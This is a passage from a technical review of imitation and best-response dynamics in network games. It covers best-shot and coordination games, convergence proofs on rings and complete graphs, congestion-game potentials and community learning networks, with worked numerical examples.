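The first is the best-shot game. An agent gets a benefit of 1 if it or any of its neighbours contributes, and contributing costs $c$, between 0 and 1. An example is buying a tool that neighbours can borrow. A contributor earns $1-c$, a non-contributor with a contributing neighbour earns 1, and a non-contributor without one earns 0.

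A player's best response is to contribute only if no neighbour does. In a Nash equilibrium, therefore, no two contributors are neighbours, and every non-contributor has a contributor next to it. Mathematicians call such a set of contributors a maximal independent set, the term used by Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2009) in *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets*. A star in which a hub has 20 neighbours with no other links has two equilibria, since either only the hub contributes or only its 20 neighbours do.

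Proportional imitation reaches none of these equilibria. On any finite connected network, it ends with no contributors unless everybody contributes at the start.

This is because, when a contributor and a non-contributor are linked, the contributor earns $1-c$ and the non-contributor earns 1, since it has a contributing neighbour. With $\Phi = 1$, the contributor copies the non-contributor with probability $c$ when it looks at that neighbour, and the non-contributor never copies the contributor. Copying between players with the same action changes nothing, so the number of contributors can fall but never rise.

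The number of contributors also cannot get stuck above zero. As long as both actions are present, a connected network has at least one link between a contributor and a non-contributor. If each agent revises with probability $q$ per round and nobody has more than $K$ neighbours, the contributor on that link switches with probability at least $qc/K$ per round. The average wait until the next contributor switches is therefore at most $K/(qc)$ rounds, and at most $n-1$ switches are needed before no contributors remain.

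Everybody then earns 0, the lowest payoff in the game, and any single agent would gain $1-c$ by contributing. The same happens on the complete graph.

Suppose the star with $c = 0.5$ starts from the equilibrium in which only the hub contributes. The hub earns 0.5 and its neighbours earn 1, but they earn more only because the hub contributes. Each time the hub revises, it copies one of them with probability one half, and once it does, all 21 agents earn nothing.

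If an agent later contributed again, its payoff would rise from 0 to 0.5, but its neighbours' payoffs would rise to 1. None of them would copy it, and it would soon copy one of them. Contributions disappear because they help the neighbours more than the contributor, which is the reverse of what made higher output spread in the Cournot duopoly.

### How fast contributors disappear

In the mean-field approximation, the share of contributors $\rho$ follows

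$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = -qc\,\rho(1-\rho), \qquad \rho(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (1/\rho_0 - 1)\,e^{cqt}},$$

where $\rho_0$ is the share at the start. Cimini and colleagues set $c = 0.5$, let a tenth of the agents revise in each round and started with half of them contributing. The formula then becomes $1/(1+e^{0.05t})$, which falls to 27% after 20 rounds, 10% after 44 and 1% after 92. Non-contribution spreads like an infection from which nobody recovers.

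They compared this curve with simulations of 10,000 agents, averaged over 20 runs, on two kinds of network. In the Erdős–Rényi random graph, every pair of agents is linked with the same probability, so degrees differ only moderately. In the scale-free network, every agent has at least three neighbours, and the number of agents with degree $k$ falls off as $k^{-2.5}$. The simulated decline matched the formula closely on both networks. Whether hubs were mostly linked to each other or to agents with few neighbours made no difference.

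The hubs that sustained cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma are no help here. A contributing hub earns $1-c$ however many neighbours it has, so it never looks more successful than a free rider next to it. (Agents without any neighbours keep their first action. A random graph of 10,000 agents with nine neighbours on average has about one of them, and it is the only kind of agent that can go on contributing.)

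When Cimini allows copying mistakes, non-contributors copy contributors with probability $\epsilon$, while contributors still copy non-contributors with probability $c$. If $\epsilon < c$, contributors disappear as before. If $\epsilon > c$, everyone ends up contributing, which isn't a Nash equilibrium either, since any agent with a neighbour could save $c$ by stopping. If $\epsilon = c$, the share of contributors stays constant in the averaged equation, but in a finite population it drifts at random until only one action remains.

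The case $\epsilon > c$ is implausible as a model of mistakes because, with $c = 0.5$, an agent would have to copy worse-off role models more readily than better-off ones.

### Best response does much better

Agents who play best responses do reach Nash equilibria. If they revise one at a time, two rounds in which every agent gets a turn are enough, according to *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* (2021). After the first round, no two neighbours both contribute, because the later of the two to revise would have chosen not to. In the second round, contributors keep contributing, and any agent still without a contributing neighbour starts to contribute. If all agents revised at once, they could alternate forever between all contributing and none contributing, which is one reason Cimini and colleagues let only a tenth of them revise per round.

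How many contribute in the end? If neighbours are random draws and degrees vary as in a random graph with mean degree $k$, an agent has no contributing neighbour with probability $e^{-k\rho}$. The share of contributors then settles where

$$\rho = e^{-k\rho}.$$

At $k = 9$ this gives a share of about 0.19. The cost $c$ doesn't appear, because a best responder only needs to know whether any neighbour contributes. The starting share doesn't matter either. If agents choose the wrong action 10% of the time, the share rises only to about 0.22.

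Cimini gives the average payoff as $1 - c\rho - \rho(1-\rho)$, which is about 0.75 when $c = 0.5$. The average payoff is 0 under imitation and would be 0.5 if everybody contributed.

The figure of 0.75 is too low, though. The last term, $\rho(1-\rho)$, stands for non-contributors who have no contributing neighbour, and a true Nash equilibrium has none, so the average payoff is exactly $1 - c\rho$. The share of contributors is also higher than 0.19. Dall'Asta and colleagues analyse a procedure that repeatedly picks a random remaining agent as a contributor and removes it together with its neighbours. It produces a share of $\ln(k+1)/k$, or 0.26 at $k = 9$, and their simulations of best response gave similar results. With a share of 0.26, the average payoff is about 0.87.

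In 2015 Cimini and colleagues wrote that the simulated share was slightly below the mean-field value, but in 2017 Cimini wrote that it was slightly above. The 2017 statement fits Dall'Asta and colleagues' result, which helps to settle the contradiction.

At this mean degree, Dall'Asta and colleagues calculate that the share of contributors in a Nash equilibrium can range from about 14% to 35%. With $c = 0.5$, even the equilibrium with the most contributors therefore gives an average payoff above 0.82. Finding the equilibrium with the fewest contributors is computationally hard, so agents who only respond to their neighbours are unlikely to reach it.

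Under best response, most contributors are agents with few neighbours, because they are less likely to have a contributor next to them. This is why scale-free networks, where such agents are common, had more contributors than random graphs with the same number of links. In the simulations the chance of contributing fell gradually with degree. Galeotti and colleagues had predicted a sharper pattern in 2010 for agents who choose once and know only their own degree and the overall distribution of degrees. In their equilibria, everybody below some degree contributes and nobody above it does.

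### Copying strangers in the best-shot game

Cimini and colleagues did not consider agents who play with their neighbours but take role models from the whole population. This case can be worked out with a short calculation. Whether agents copy competitors or strangers matters here too, as it did in Cournot markets, where it decided the outcome.

Suppose that everybody has $k$ neighbours in a large population. A contributor earns $1-c$ as before. A non-contributor somewhere else in the network has no contributing neighbour with probability $(1-\rho)^k$, so it earns $1-(1-\rho)^k$ on average. The difference between the two averages is $(1-\rho)^k - c$, and proportional imitation gives

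$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = q\,\rho(1-\rho)\left[(1-\rho)^k - c\right].$$

The share of contributors grows when they are rare, because the bracket is then positive, and shrinks when they are common. The share settles where $(1-\rho)^k = c$, which is about 0.074 for $c = 0.5$ and $k = 9$. In a large but finite population, it stays near this level for a long time, but not permanently.

This rest point is the symmetric mixed Nash equilibrium, in which everybody contributes with the same probability and nobody can expect to gain by changing theirs. The same condition arises in the volunteer's dilemma, where a group benefits if enough members volunteer. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) derives a replicator equation for that game. The equation's condition for a steady share of volunteers reduces to this one when one volunteer is enough and volunteers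 get no reward.

In this equilibrium, agents choose without knowing what their neighbours do. Given their neighbours' actual choices, about 46% of all agents would gain by contributing, because half of the non-contributors have no contributing neighbour.

| Rule, with $c = 0.5$ and nine neighbours on average | Share contributing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating neighbours | 0 | 0 |
| Imitating strangers | 0.07 | 0.50 |
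| Best response, mean-field estimate | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Best response, using Dall'Asta and colleagues' share | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Everybody contributes | 1 | 0.50 |

Strangers are better role models because the observer's own contribution doesn't raise their payoffs. Every neighbour a contributor looks at is either another contributor or a free rider who earns 1. Among strangers, the contributor also sees non-contributors who earn nothing, and learns that not contributing is risky.

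### A game that rewards agreement

In the second game, a contributor with $m$ contributing neighbours earns $\alpha m - c$, and everybody else earns 0. Contributing could mean paying $c$ for a messaging service that is worth $\alpha$ for every neighbour who also uses it. Since $\alpha$ is smaller than $c$, a contributor with only one contributing neighbour earns less than 0.

If everybody has about $k$ neighbours, a contributor earns $\alpha k\rho - c$ on average, and the mean-field equation is

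$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \frac{q}{\Phi}\,\rho(1-\rho)(\alpha k\rho - c).$$

The last factor is zero at $\rho = c/(\alpha k)$. Above that share, contributors earn more than others and take over. Below it they earn less and disappear. A population that starts with a share $\rho_0$ of contributors therefore ends with everybody contributing if $\alpha$ exceeds

$$\alpha_c = \frac{c}{k\rho_0},$$

and with nobody contributing if $\alpha$ is smaller. For $c = 0.5$, $k = 9$ and $\rho_0 = 0.5$, the threshold is about 0.11. In Cimini and colleagues' simulations on random graphs, the outcome did switch abruptly from one extreme to the other. The switch came at a somewhat smaller $\alpha$ than the formula gives, and the gap narrowed as the mean degree grew.

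Imitators can still fail to reach an outcome with a positive average payoff. If everybody contributes, the average payoff is $\alpha k - c$, which is positive if $\alpha$ is above $c/k$, or 0.056 here. At $\alpha = 0.1$, that average is 0.4, but imitators who start at one half end with nobody contributing and a payoff of zero.

Cimini concludes that imitation works well in this game because it leads to Nash equilibria. Universal non-contribution is always a Nash equilibrium, but universal contribution is one only if even the agent with the fewest neighbours gains from contributing, so $\alpha$ must exceed $c$ divided by the smallest degree in the network. Cimini also states this condition, which is demanding.

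Imitation can leave an agent with a single neighbour contributing at a loss. Let $c = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, and suppose the neighbour contributes and has eight other contributing neighbours. The neighbour earns $8 \times 0.3 - 0.5 = 1.9$ while the agent earns 0, so the agent may copy it. The agent then earns $0.3 - 0.5 = -0.2$. It would earn 0 if it stopped, but it has no non-contributor to copy as long as its only neighbour contributes. Since $\alpha$ is always below $c$, universal contribution is not a Nash equilibrium on any network that contains an agent with a single neighbour.

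Agents with several neighbours can lose in the same way. At $\alpha = 0.12$, just above the threshold, contributing raises an agent's payoff only if at least five of its neighbours contribute. On a random graph with mean degree 9, about 5.5% of agents have four neighbours or fewer, and all of them would gain if they stopped contributing. Best responders with so few neighbours never contribute. Cimini and colleagues found many Nash equilibria with intermediate levels of contribution just above the transition.

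Copying mistakes can turn the tipping point into a stable level, a stranger effect than they have in the best-shot game. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and $k = 9$, the tipping point is at 28% contributors. If the largest degree is 20, then $\Phi = 4$, and with $\epsilon = 0.05$ any population that starts between about 17% and 39% moves towards 28%. At a share of 35%, for instance, contributors earn 0.13 on average. A non-contributor copies one with probability only $0.13/4 \approx 0.03$, while a contributor mistakenly copies a non-contributor with probability 0.05. The level is stable because of how Cimini defines mistakes, with $\epsilon$ staying the same however small the payoff difference is.

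### Contribution with almost no incentive

Scale-free networks change the threshold. Following a link leads to a hub more often than picking an agent at random does, so role models have more neighbours than the average agent. Their mean degree is the mean of the squared degrees divided by the mean degree, or $\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle$, and this takes the place of $k$ in the threshold:

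$$\alpha_c = \frac{c\,\langle k\rangle}{\rho_0\,\langle k^2\rangle}.$$

On a random graph, $\langle k^2\rangle/\langle k\rangle$ is $\langle k\rangle + 1$, so the threshold at mean degree 9 is 0.10 instead of 0.11. This may partly explain why the simulated switch came early.

On a scale-free network the difference is much larger and grows with the network's size. Cimini and colleagues kept every degree below $\sqrt{n}$. For their networks, with $c = 0.5$ and half the agents contributing at the start, the formula gives the following thresholds.

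| Agents | Upper limit on degree | Mean degree | Mean degree of a role model | $\alpha_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32 | 6.4 | 9.7 | 0.103 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 7.5 | 17.3 | 0.058 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 8.1 | 30.8 | 0.032 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 8.5 | 54.8 | 0.018 |

As the network grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero. The largest hubs eventually have so many contributing neighbours that contributing benefits them however small $\alpha$ is, and others copy them. Simulations confirmed that the point at which contributors begin to survive moves towards zero as networks grow.

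Above that point, the equations predict an abrupt switch to universal contribution, as on random graphs, but in the simulations contribution rose gradually with $\alpha$, through intermediate levels that were not Nash equilibria. Universal contribution became a Nash equilibrium only from $\alpha = 0.5/3 \approx 0.17$, because the smallest degree was three. The rise was even more gradual when hubs were mostly linked to each other, and sharper when they were mostly linked to agents with few neighbours.

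An example shows how an intermediate level can last. Let $c = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.12$, and suppose that six agents are all neighbours of each other. Each also has a different neighbour outside the group, and these six outsiders are not linked to each other. If only the group contributes, each member earns $5 \times 0.12 - 0.5 = 0.1$, and this is a Nash equilibrium.

Imitation disturbs this state. An outsider earns 0, so it may copy its neighbour in the group, after which it earns $0.12 - 0.5 = -0.38$. Its other neighbours earn 0 and don't copy it. Sooner or later it copies one of them and stops contributing, and the cycle can begin again. The six in the group never stop, because they always earn more than the non-contributors next to them. So contribution doesn't die out or spread any further, and the outsiders keep switching forever. The mean-field equations miss this kind of barrier because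 they treat neighbours as fresh random draws, so that every agent meets a hub now and then.

Contribution at a very small $\alpha$ can also leave agents worse off on average than if nobody contributed. In the network of a million agents, $\alpha = 0.02$ is just above the threshold, and the equations predict that everybody contributes. The average payoff would then be about −0.33, compared with 0 if nobody contributed. About 96% of agents have fewer than 25 neighbours, and at this $\alpha$ they lose by contributing even if all their neighbours contribute.

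Best response also keeps some contributors at any positive $\alpha$ on an infinitely large network of this kind, but far fewer. In Cimini's approximation, only agents above a certain degree contribute. At $\alpha = 0.02$ the cutoff is about 208 neighbours, and fewer than 0.2% of agents have that many. Those agents have a large share of all the links, so they meet each other often enough to make contributing worthwhile.

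### Agents who want different things

So far every agent has had the same payoffs from the same situation. In *Equilibria, information and frustration in heterogeneous network games with conflicting preferences*, Mazzoli and Sánchez drop this assumption. Each agent likes one of two actions better. In their coordination game it earns

$$\lambda\,(1 + \text{number of neighbours who use the same action}),$$

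where $\lambda$ is $a$ if the agent uses the action it likes and $b$ if it uses the other, with $b < a < 2b$. In their anti-coordination game, the neighbours who use the *other* action count instead. An agent is frustrated, in their terms, if it ends up using the action it likes less.

A best responder weighs its own preference against its neighbours' actions. With $a = 1.5$, $b = 1$ and ten neighbours, it sticks to its favourite action in the coordination game if at least four neighbours use it. A proportional imitator doesn't make this comparison and may copy a neighbour with the opposite preference. Suppose five of its ten neighbours use its favourite action, so it earns $1.5 \times 6 = 9$. It observes a neighbour who prefers and uses the other action, and who earns $1.5 \times 7 = 10.5$ by agreeing with six of its own neighbours. If the imitator copies this neighbour, it still agrees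 with five neighbours but earns only $1 \times 6 = 6$.

Mazzoli and Sánchez simulated 100 agents on random graphs and Barabási–Albert networks. In the coordination game, under both update rules, everyone ended up using the majority's preferred action for a wide range of preference splits. Under imitation, both actions remained in use on random graphs only when preferences were split nearly evenly, but on Barabási–Albert networks they did so for almost every split. When the split was even and the two actions gave almost the same payoff, imitators ignored their preferences, and about half ended up frustrated.

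These results for imitation come from only ten runs per setting, because imitators often took much longer to settle than best responders. Population size may also matter. When Mazzoli and Sánchez raised the number of best responders to 1,000, mixed outcomes became much rarer, but they report no such check for imitators.

In most of Mazzoli and Sánchez's simulations of the anti-coordination game, imitators kept both actions in use and did about as well as best responders at differing from their neighbours. This is the more surprising case, because Cimini had suggested that imitation, by making agents alike when they should differ, is likely to go wrong in games of strategic substitutes generally.

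The payoffs explain the difference. If we ignore preferences, an agent in the anti-coordination game earns more when its action is rare, so others copy the rare action until the two actions are about equally common. The snowdrift game works similarly in a mixed population. In the best-shot game, a contributor earns less than the free riders it supports, however rare contributors are, and this causes the collapse. Many games of strategic substitutes don't give free riders this constant advantage.

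Imitation still fails in the anti-coordination game when everybody has the same preference. All agents then start with the action they like, so nobody can copy the other action. With five neighbours and the payoffs above, each agent earns 1.5 but could earn 6 by switching alone.

Mazzoli and Sánchez compare their coordination results with an experiment by Goyal and colleagues in which every player was linked to every other. The players usually all settled on one action, even when their preferences were split almost evenly. In the simulations, mixed outcomes also became rarer as agents had more neighbours. Mazzoli and Sánchez therefore suggest that more links between two communities could help them agree, although the minority would then use an action it likes less.

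## 2008–2022: what has been proved about convergence

Averaged equations can miss what happens on an actual network, as they did for the coordination game on scale-free networks. Proofs that follow individual agents avoid this problem, but they cover only special networks or special games. Cooper and colleagues give such proofs for two extremes, the ring and the complete graph, with all agents revising their strategies at once. On the ring, each agent independently starts as a cooperator with the same probability, and the results hold with probability approaching 1 as the ring grows.

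### Blocks on a ring

Agents on a ring form alternating blocks of cooperators and defectors, and only those at the end of a block can switch. At the end of a block of two or more, a cooperator earns $1 + S$ and a defector earns $T$, as in the earlier frozen example. A cooperator who forms a block alone earns $2S$, and a defector who does so earns $2T$.

| Payoffs | Final state | Rounds needed, at most proportional to |
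|---|---|---|
| $T > S+1$ | all defect | $\log n$ |
| $T = S+1$ | frozen, with blocks of two or more on both sides | $\log n$ |
| $(S+1)/2 < T < S+1$ | all cooperate | $n$ |
| $T = (S+1)/2$ | frozen, with lone defectors between blocks of two or more cooperators | $\log n$ |
| $T < (S+1)/2$ | all cooperate | $\log n$ |

For the first row, the theorem gives a time limit proportional to $n$, while the proof and the summary give $\log n$. The proof is right for a random start. Defectors never switch, so the process ends when the longest block of cooperators, which shrinks from both ends, is gone, and a random start produces no block much longer than $\log n$. In a prisoner's dilemma with $T = 1.4$ and $S = -0.2$, a block of ten cooperators lasts about 50 rounds on average. If 1,000 agents choose at random, the longest block has nine or ten members, and among a million agents it has only about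 twice as many. The time is proportional to $n$ only from a special start, such as a single defector among $n-1$ cooperators.

The third row is the hardest to prove because a border can move both ways. Where a long block of cooperators meets a long block of defectors, the cooperator at the border earns more than the defector, so cooperation advances. But once a block of defectors has shrunk to one, that defector earns $2T$, more than its neighbours' $1+S$, and they may copy it. The block grows to two or three and then shrinks again. It disappears only when it has two members and both switch in the same round.

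A block of four cooperators can disappear in this case, although Cooper and colleagues argue that it can't. They reason that lone defectors on both sides can shorten it only to two before it starts to grow again. But if the cooperators on the far side of each gap advance first, the remaining pair again faces a lone defector on each side, and both members may copy the defectors. This requires other cooperators to gain ground, and on a large ring it is extremely unlikely that all the blocks disappear. The limit of $n$ rounds may also be much too high, because it adds up delays that run in parallel.

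Small rings can end in universal defection when $T$ lies between $2S$ and $S+1$. A lone cooperator then earns less than the defectors beside it and dies out, so cooperation needs at least two neighbouring cooperators to get started. In simulations of 100 agents with such payoffs, about 40% of runs ended in universal defection when 10% of agents cooperated at first, which is roughly the probability that no two cooperators start next to each other. When 25% cooperated at first, more than 98% of runs ended in universal cooperation.

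### Which outcomes are Nash equilibria

Except in the case of ties, a large ring ends in a consensus state. In the prisoner's dilemma, $T$ always exceeds $1+S$ and everyone ends up defecting, which is a Nash equilibrium. The consensus state is also a Nash equilibrium in the stag hunt, but never in the snowdrift game.

In a snowdrift game on a ring with $T = 1.3$ and $S = 0.5$, everyone ends up cooperating and earns 2, although any single agent would earn 2.6 by defecting. In a Nash equilibrium, lone defectors separate blocks of one or two cooperators, so between half and two thirds of agents cooperate. Imitation destroys this pattern because each defector earns 2.6 and the cooperators beside it earn at most 1.5.

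The tie at $T = (S+1)/2$ can occur only in the stag hunt and the harmony game. The frozen mixture there is not a Nash equilibrium either, since a lone defector earns $2T$, less than the 2 it would earn by cooperating.

The third row of the table also depends on all agents revising at once. If they revise one at a time, at least one defector always remains, because a pair of defectors can never switch together and a lone defector earns more than both neighbours, so it never switches. Separate gaps move around the ring and merge when the cooperators between them disappear. Eventually one gap is left, and it keeps alternating between one defector and two. This applies to every snowdrift game with $T < S+1$ and to some stag hunts. For example, a stag hunt with $T = 0.7$ and $S = -0.2$ reaches a Nash equilibrium under simultaneous revision, but under one-at-a-time revision it keeps one or two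 defectors, each of whom would earn more by cooperating.

### Everybody linked to everybody

On the complete graph, the same snowdrift game with $T = 1.3$ and $S = 0.5$ has a balance point at a cooperating share of $0.5/0.8$, or 62.5%. Cooper and colleagues prove that a large population gets close to this share in a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$. It then either stops changing or, like the earlier population of eleven, stays nearby for a time exponential in $n$. When the population does reach consensus, cooperation is more likely if the balance point is above one half, because fewer agents then have to switch in the same round to reach full cooperation than to reach full defection.

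These agents earn 1 per game on the ring and about 0.81 on the complete graph. When $T = 1.6$, they do better on the complete graph, where about 45% of them cooperate, than on the ring, where everyone defects and earns nothing.

In the stag hunt on the complete graph, the outcome depends on the starting share of cooperators. With $T = 0.7$ and $S = -0.2$, cooperation takes over if more than 40% cooperate at the start, and defection takes over if fewer do. A large ring with the same payoffs ends in universal cooperation even if only 30% cooperate at the start. Lowering $S$ to $-0.5$ can reverse the comparison: if 80% cooperate at the start, cooperation takes over on the complete graph, but defection takes over on the ring.

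### Eleven agents who never reach equilibrium

Suppose eleven agents all play each other and revise one at a time, with $T = 1.3$ and $S = 0.5$. The balance point is $(11 \times 0.5 - 1)/0.8 = 5.625$, which is not a whole number, so the agents can't freeze.

| Cooperators | A cooperator earns | A defector earns | A cooperator who switched would earn | A defector who switched would earn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
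| 5 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 8.0 | 9.1 | 7.8 | 8.5 |

Imitators compare the second column with the third. At five cooperators, only defectors switch, and at six, only cooperators do, so the number of cooperators alternates between five and six forever. Since $\Phi = 13$, the move from five to six takes about 95 individual revisions on average, and the move back takes about 159. The population therefore spends five eighths of its time at six, and the long-run average number of cooperators is exactly 5.625.

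Only the state with seven cooperators is a Nash equilibrium. A population that starts there moves away under imitation, because the defectors earn 1.1 more than the cooperators. In the earlier example with eleven agents and $T = 1.5$, the population kept passing through a Nash equilibrium, but here it never returns to one. When there are six cooperators, a cooperator who copies a defector does so because the defector earned 0.3 more, but its own payoff then falls from 7.5 to 6.5.

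Imitation balances at a different number because an agent doesn't play against itself. A cooperator faces one cooperator fewer than a defector does, so equal earnings do not mean that switching would leave an agent's payoff unchanged. For an agent to be indifferent between its two actions, the number of cooperators among the *others* must be

$$\frac{(n-1)S}{S+T-1},$$

which is 6.25 here. The number of cooperators in a Nash equilibrium lies between this value and one more. The balance point of imitation is lower by $(1-S)/(S+T-1)$, or 0.625. The gap is therefore between 0.625 and 1.625 cooperators, however large the population is. With 1,000 agents, imitation keeps the number of cooperators near 623.75 and the Nash equilibrium has 625, a difference of about an eighth of a percentage point.

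### Congestion games

Another way to prove convergence is to find a number, which economists call a potential, that moves in the same direction every time a player switches strategy. If such a number exists and there are only finitely many states, switching must stop.

Congestion games have such a number. Drivers choose among routes, and the travel time on each road increases with the number of drivers using it. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that the following sum is a potential:

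$$V = \sum_e \sum_{i=1}^{x_e} \ell_e(i),$$

where $x_e$ is the number of drivers on road $e$ and $\ell_e(i)$ is the travel time there with $i$ drivers. When one driver changes route, $V$ changes by exactly as much as that driver's travel time.

Ackermann, Berenbrink and colleagues, in *Concurrent Imitation Dynamics in Congestion Games*, whose first version dates from 2008, use this potential to analyse imitation. In each round, every driver looks at another driver chosen at random from the whole population. It works out how much time it would save on that driver's route if nobody else moved. If the saving exceeds a threshold $\nu$, it switches with probability

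$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\cdot\frac{\text{time saved}}{\text{current travel time}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant and $d$ measures how steeply travel times rise. If a 1% increase in traffic never lengthens the travel time on a road by more than 2%, for instance, then $d = 2$. Dividing by $d$ keeps too many drivers from moving to the same fast road at once.

Ackermann and colleagues prove that $V$ falls on average in every round until the drivers reach an imitation-stable state, in which nobody could save more than $\nu$ by switching to a route already in use. This can take very long, because the last improvements may be small and rarely happen. If drivers move one at a time and accept any saving, there are even networks on which every possible sequence of switches is exponentially long. But a looser kind of stability comes quickly. Suppose it is enough that at most a share $\delta$ of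 drivers have travel times further than a fraction $\varepsilon$ from the average, apart from the small allowance $\nu$. The expected number of rounds until this happens is at most proportional to

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2\delta}\log\frac{V_{\text{start}}}{V_{\min}},$$

which grows only logarithmically with the number of drivers if the longest possible travel time is fixed.

Unlike proportional imitators, these drivers calculate what their own travel time would be if they switched roads. For example, eleven drivers might choose between two roads, one that takes a minute per driver on it and one that takes two. If eight take the first road and three the second, the travel times are 8 and 6 minutes. Nobody gains by moving to the second road, because a fourth driver would raise its travel time to 8. If seven take the first and four the second, the times are 7 and 8 minutes, and again nobody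 gains by moving. Both splits are Nash equilibria and give $V$ its minimum value, 48. Ackermann-style drivers stay put at either split, but proportional imitators who revise one at a time keep moving back and forth between the two.

An imitation-stable state need not be a Nash equilibrium. If all eleven drivers use the second road, each takes 22 minutes. A driver who switched to the first road would take one minute, but no one switches because there is nobody on that road to imitate.

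Ackermann and colleagues show that this problem goes away in large populations if the routes are single parallel roads, travel times start from zero on an empty road, and drivers choose at random in the first round. The probability that any road empties within a reasonable number of rounds then falls exponentially with the number of drivers. With many drivers, the threshold $\nu$ is no longer needed, and they very probably reach a Nash equilibrium. If travel times are proportional to traffic and every road would carry enough drivers in the best split, the expected average travel time under imitation is at most about three times the lowest possible.

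In other networks, drivers sometimes try a route at random instead of looking at another driver. With suitable switching probabilities, they always reach a Nash equilibrium eventually, because they can still try a route that no one is using.

### Learning through a network of communities

The potential argument also works for proportional imitation itself if the population is large enough to treat as continuous. Write $y_i$ for the share of the population that uses action $i$, and $r_i$ for what the action pays, which depends only on these shares. A function $V$ of the shares is now a potential if

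$$r_j - r_i = \frac{\partial V}{\partial y_j} - \frac{\partial V}{\partial y_i}$$

for all pairs of actions. Here a higher potential is better. Every game with two actions has one. In the snowdrift game, $V = Sy - (S+T-1)y^2/2$, where $y$ is the cooperating share, and its peak is at the balance point.

Zino, Como and Fagnani (2017), in *On imitation dynamics in potential population games*, study a single mixed population. They allow any imitation rule under which, when users of two actions meet, more agents switch to the better action than to the worse one. Proportional imitation and the Fermi rule both qualify. Play converges to the Nash equilibria of the game restricted to the actions present at the start.

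Como, Fagnani and Zino (2020), in *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks*, then divide the population into communities, such as age groups, whose members meet some communities more often than others. All agents still play against the whole population, so an action has the same payoff in every community, and the network affects only whom they learn from.

If $\Lambda_{ij}$ is the rate at which users of $i$ meet users of $j$, summed over all communities, proportional imitation gives

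$$\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac12\sum_{i,j}\Lambda_{ij}(r_i - r_j)^2.$$

This can't be negative, so the potential never falls. On a connected network, it stops rising only when all the actions in use have the same payoff. Como and colleagues call such a state a restricted Nash equilibrium, because it would be a Nash equilibrium if the unused actions didn't exist. Every consensus state is a restricted Nash equilibrium.

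To show that play reaches a true Nash equilibrium, they need four conditions:

- The game has a potential.
- The community network is connected.
- Influence is mutual, so that two communities learn from each other at equal rates.
- Every action has some users at the start.

With two actions, these conditions are sufficient. With three or more, they still allow play to approach a restricted equilibrium that isn't a Nash equilibrium, provided that one of the actions unused there is also unused in some Nash equilibrium. Requiring every Nash equilibrium to use all the actions rules this out. Without a potential, play may never settle. For example, Como and colleagues show rock-paper-scissors cycling across two communities under the Fermi rule.

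The condition on mutual influence may matter less for proportional imitation. In Como and colleagues' example, a population leaves a Nash equilibrium because influence is unequal, but its agents also copy role models who earn no more than they do. Proportional imitators copy only those who earn more, so they would stay at the equilibrium.

Under proportional imitation, communities can keep different mixes of actions even when the population as a whole reaches a Nash equilibrium. In one simulation, three actions have payoffs of $-2y_0$, $-4y_1$ and $-6y_2$, where $y_i$ is the share of the population using action $i$, like roads with different capacities. The only Nash equilibrium has shares of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. Two communities, with 70% and 30% of the population, reached these shares overall under both proportional imitation and the Fermi rule. Under the Fermi rule, each community also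 reached them separately, because its members kept copying each other after payoffs had become equal. Proportional imitators stopped copying at that point, so the communities stayed different.

The theorem applies to the snowdrift game with $T = 1.3$ and $S = 0.5$ when many communities are arranged in a ring and members learn only from their own community and the two next to it. The cooperating share still goes to 62.5% from any mixed start. The network matters much more when it also determines payoffs, as it did on the ring of single agents, who played only with their neighbours and all ended up cooperating.

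### Agents with different payoffs

All these proofs benefit from the assumption that agents who take the same action in the same surroundings earn the same payoff, except the proof for congestion games, where only travel times matter. *Asynchronous Decision-Making Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations* (Fu and Ramazi, 2020) drops this assumption and lets each agent have its own values of $R$, $S$, $T$ and $P$. All agents play each other, and one at a time they copy the highest earner in the population, unless a cooperator and a defector tie for first place.

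Fu and Ramazi prove that the population always settles if everyone has coordination payoffs, as in the stag hunt, or if everyone has prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Lasting fluctuations therefore require some agents with anti-coordination payoffs, as in the snowdrift game. These agents do best when they use the rarer action. If one of them earns the most by cooperating, others copy it until cooperation is common, and then a defector may earn the most.

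The order in which agents revise can decide whether a mixed population settles. In an example with 100 agents, 82 have anti-coordination payoffs and 18 have coordination payoffs. (The paper's text swaps the labels of two of the four types, but the payoffs are clear.) All runs start with the same 35 cooperators. One run settled after 59 steps, while in others the number of cooperators kept moving between 37 and 63. Apart from the two consensus states, almost all equilibria of such a mixed population are unstable.

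These results need not apply to proportional imitators. Fu and Ramazi's agents all copy the same top earner, but two proportional imitators may copy different role models in the same round and switch strategies in opposite directions.

### Playing and learning with the same neighbours

None of these theorems covers proportional imitation on an arbitrary network where agents also play with their neighbours. The missing piece isn't a potential, because the games in question have one. For any network and any values of $S$ and $T$, let

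$$V = (1-T)L_{CC} - S\,L_{DD},$$

where $L_{CC}$ is the number of links between cooperators and $L_{DD}$ the number of links between defectors. When one agent switches, $V$ changes by exactly as much as that agent's payoff. If agents revise one at a time and switch only when they gain, $V$ rises with every switch, and they must stop at some point. Under best response they stop at a Nash equilibrium.

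Proportional imitators may lower $V$, because switching can reduce an agent's own payoff. On a ring with $T = 1.3$ and $S = 0.5$, the alternating pattern of cooperators and defectors has the highest possible value, $V = 0$, while universal cooperation has $V = -0.3n$. Yet imitation leads away from the alternating pattern. If everyone revises at once, a large ring with these payoffs and a random start very probably ends at universal cooperation.

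In the communities that Como and colleagues study, everyone who plays the same action gets the same payoff, so an agent who copies a higher-earning role model earns more too. On a network with local payoffs, the role model may earn more because of its neighbours rather than its action, so copying it may not help.

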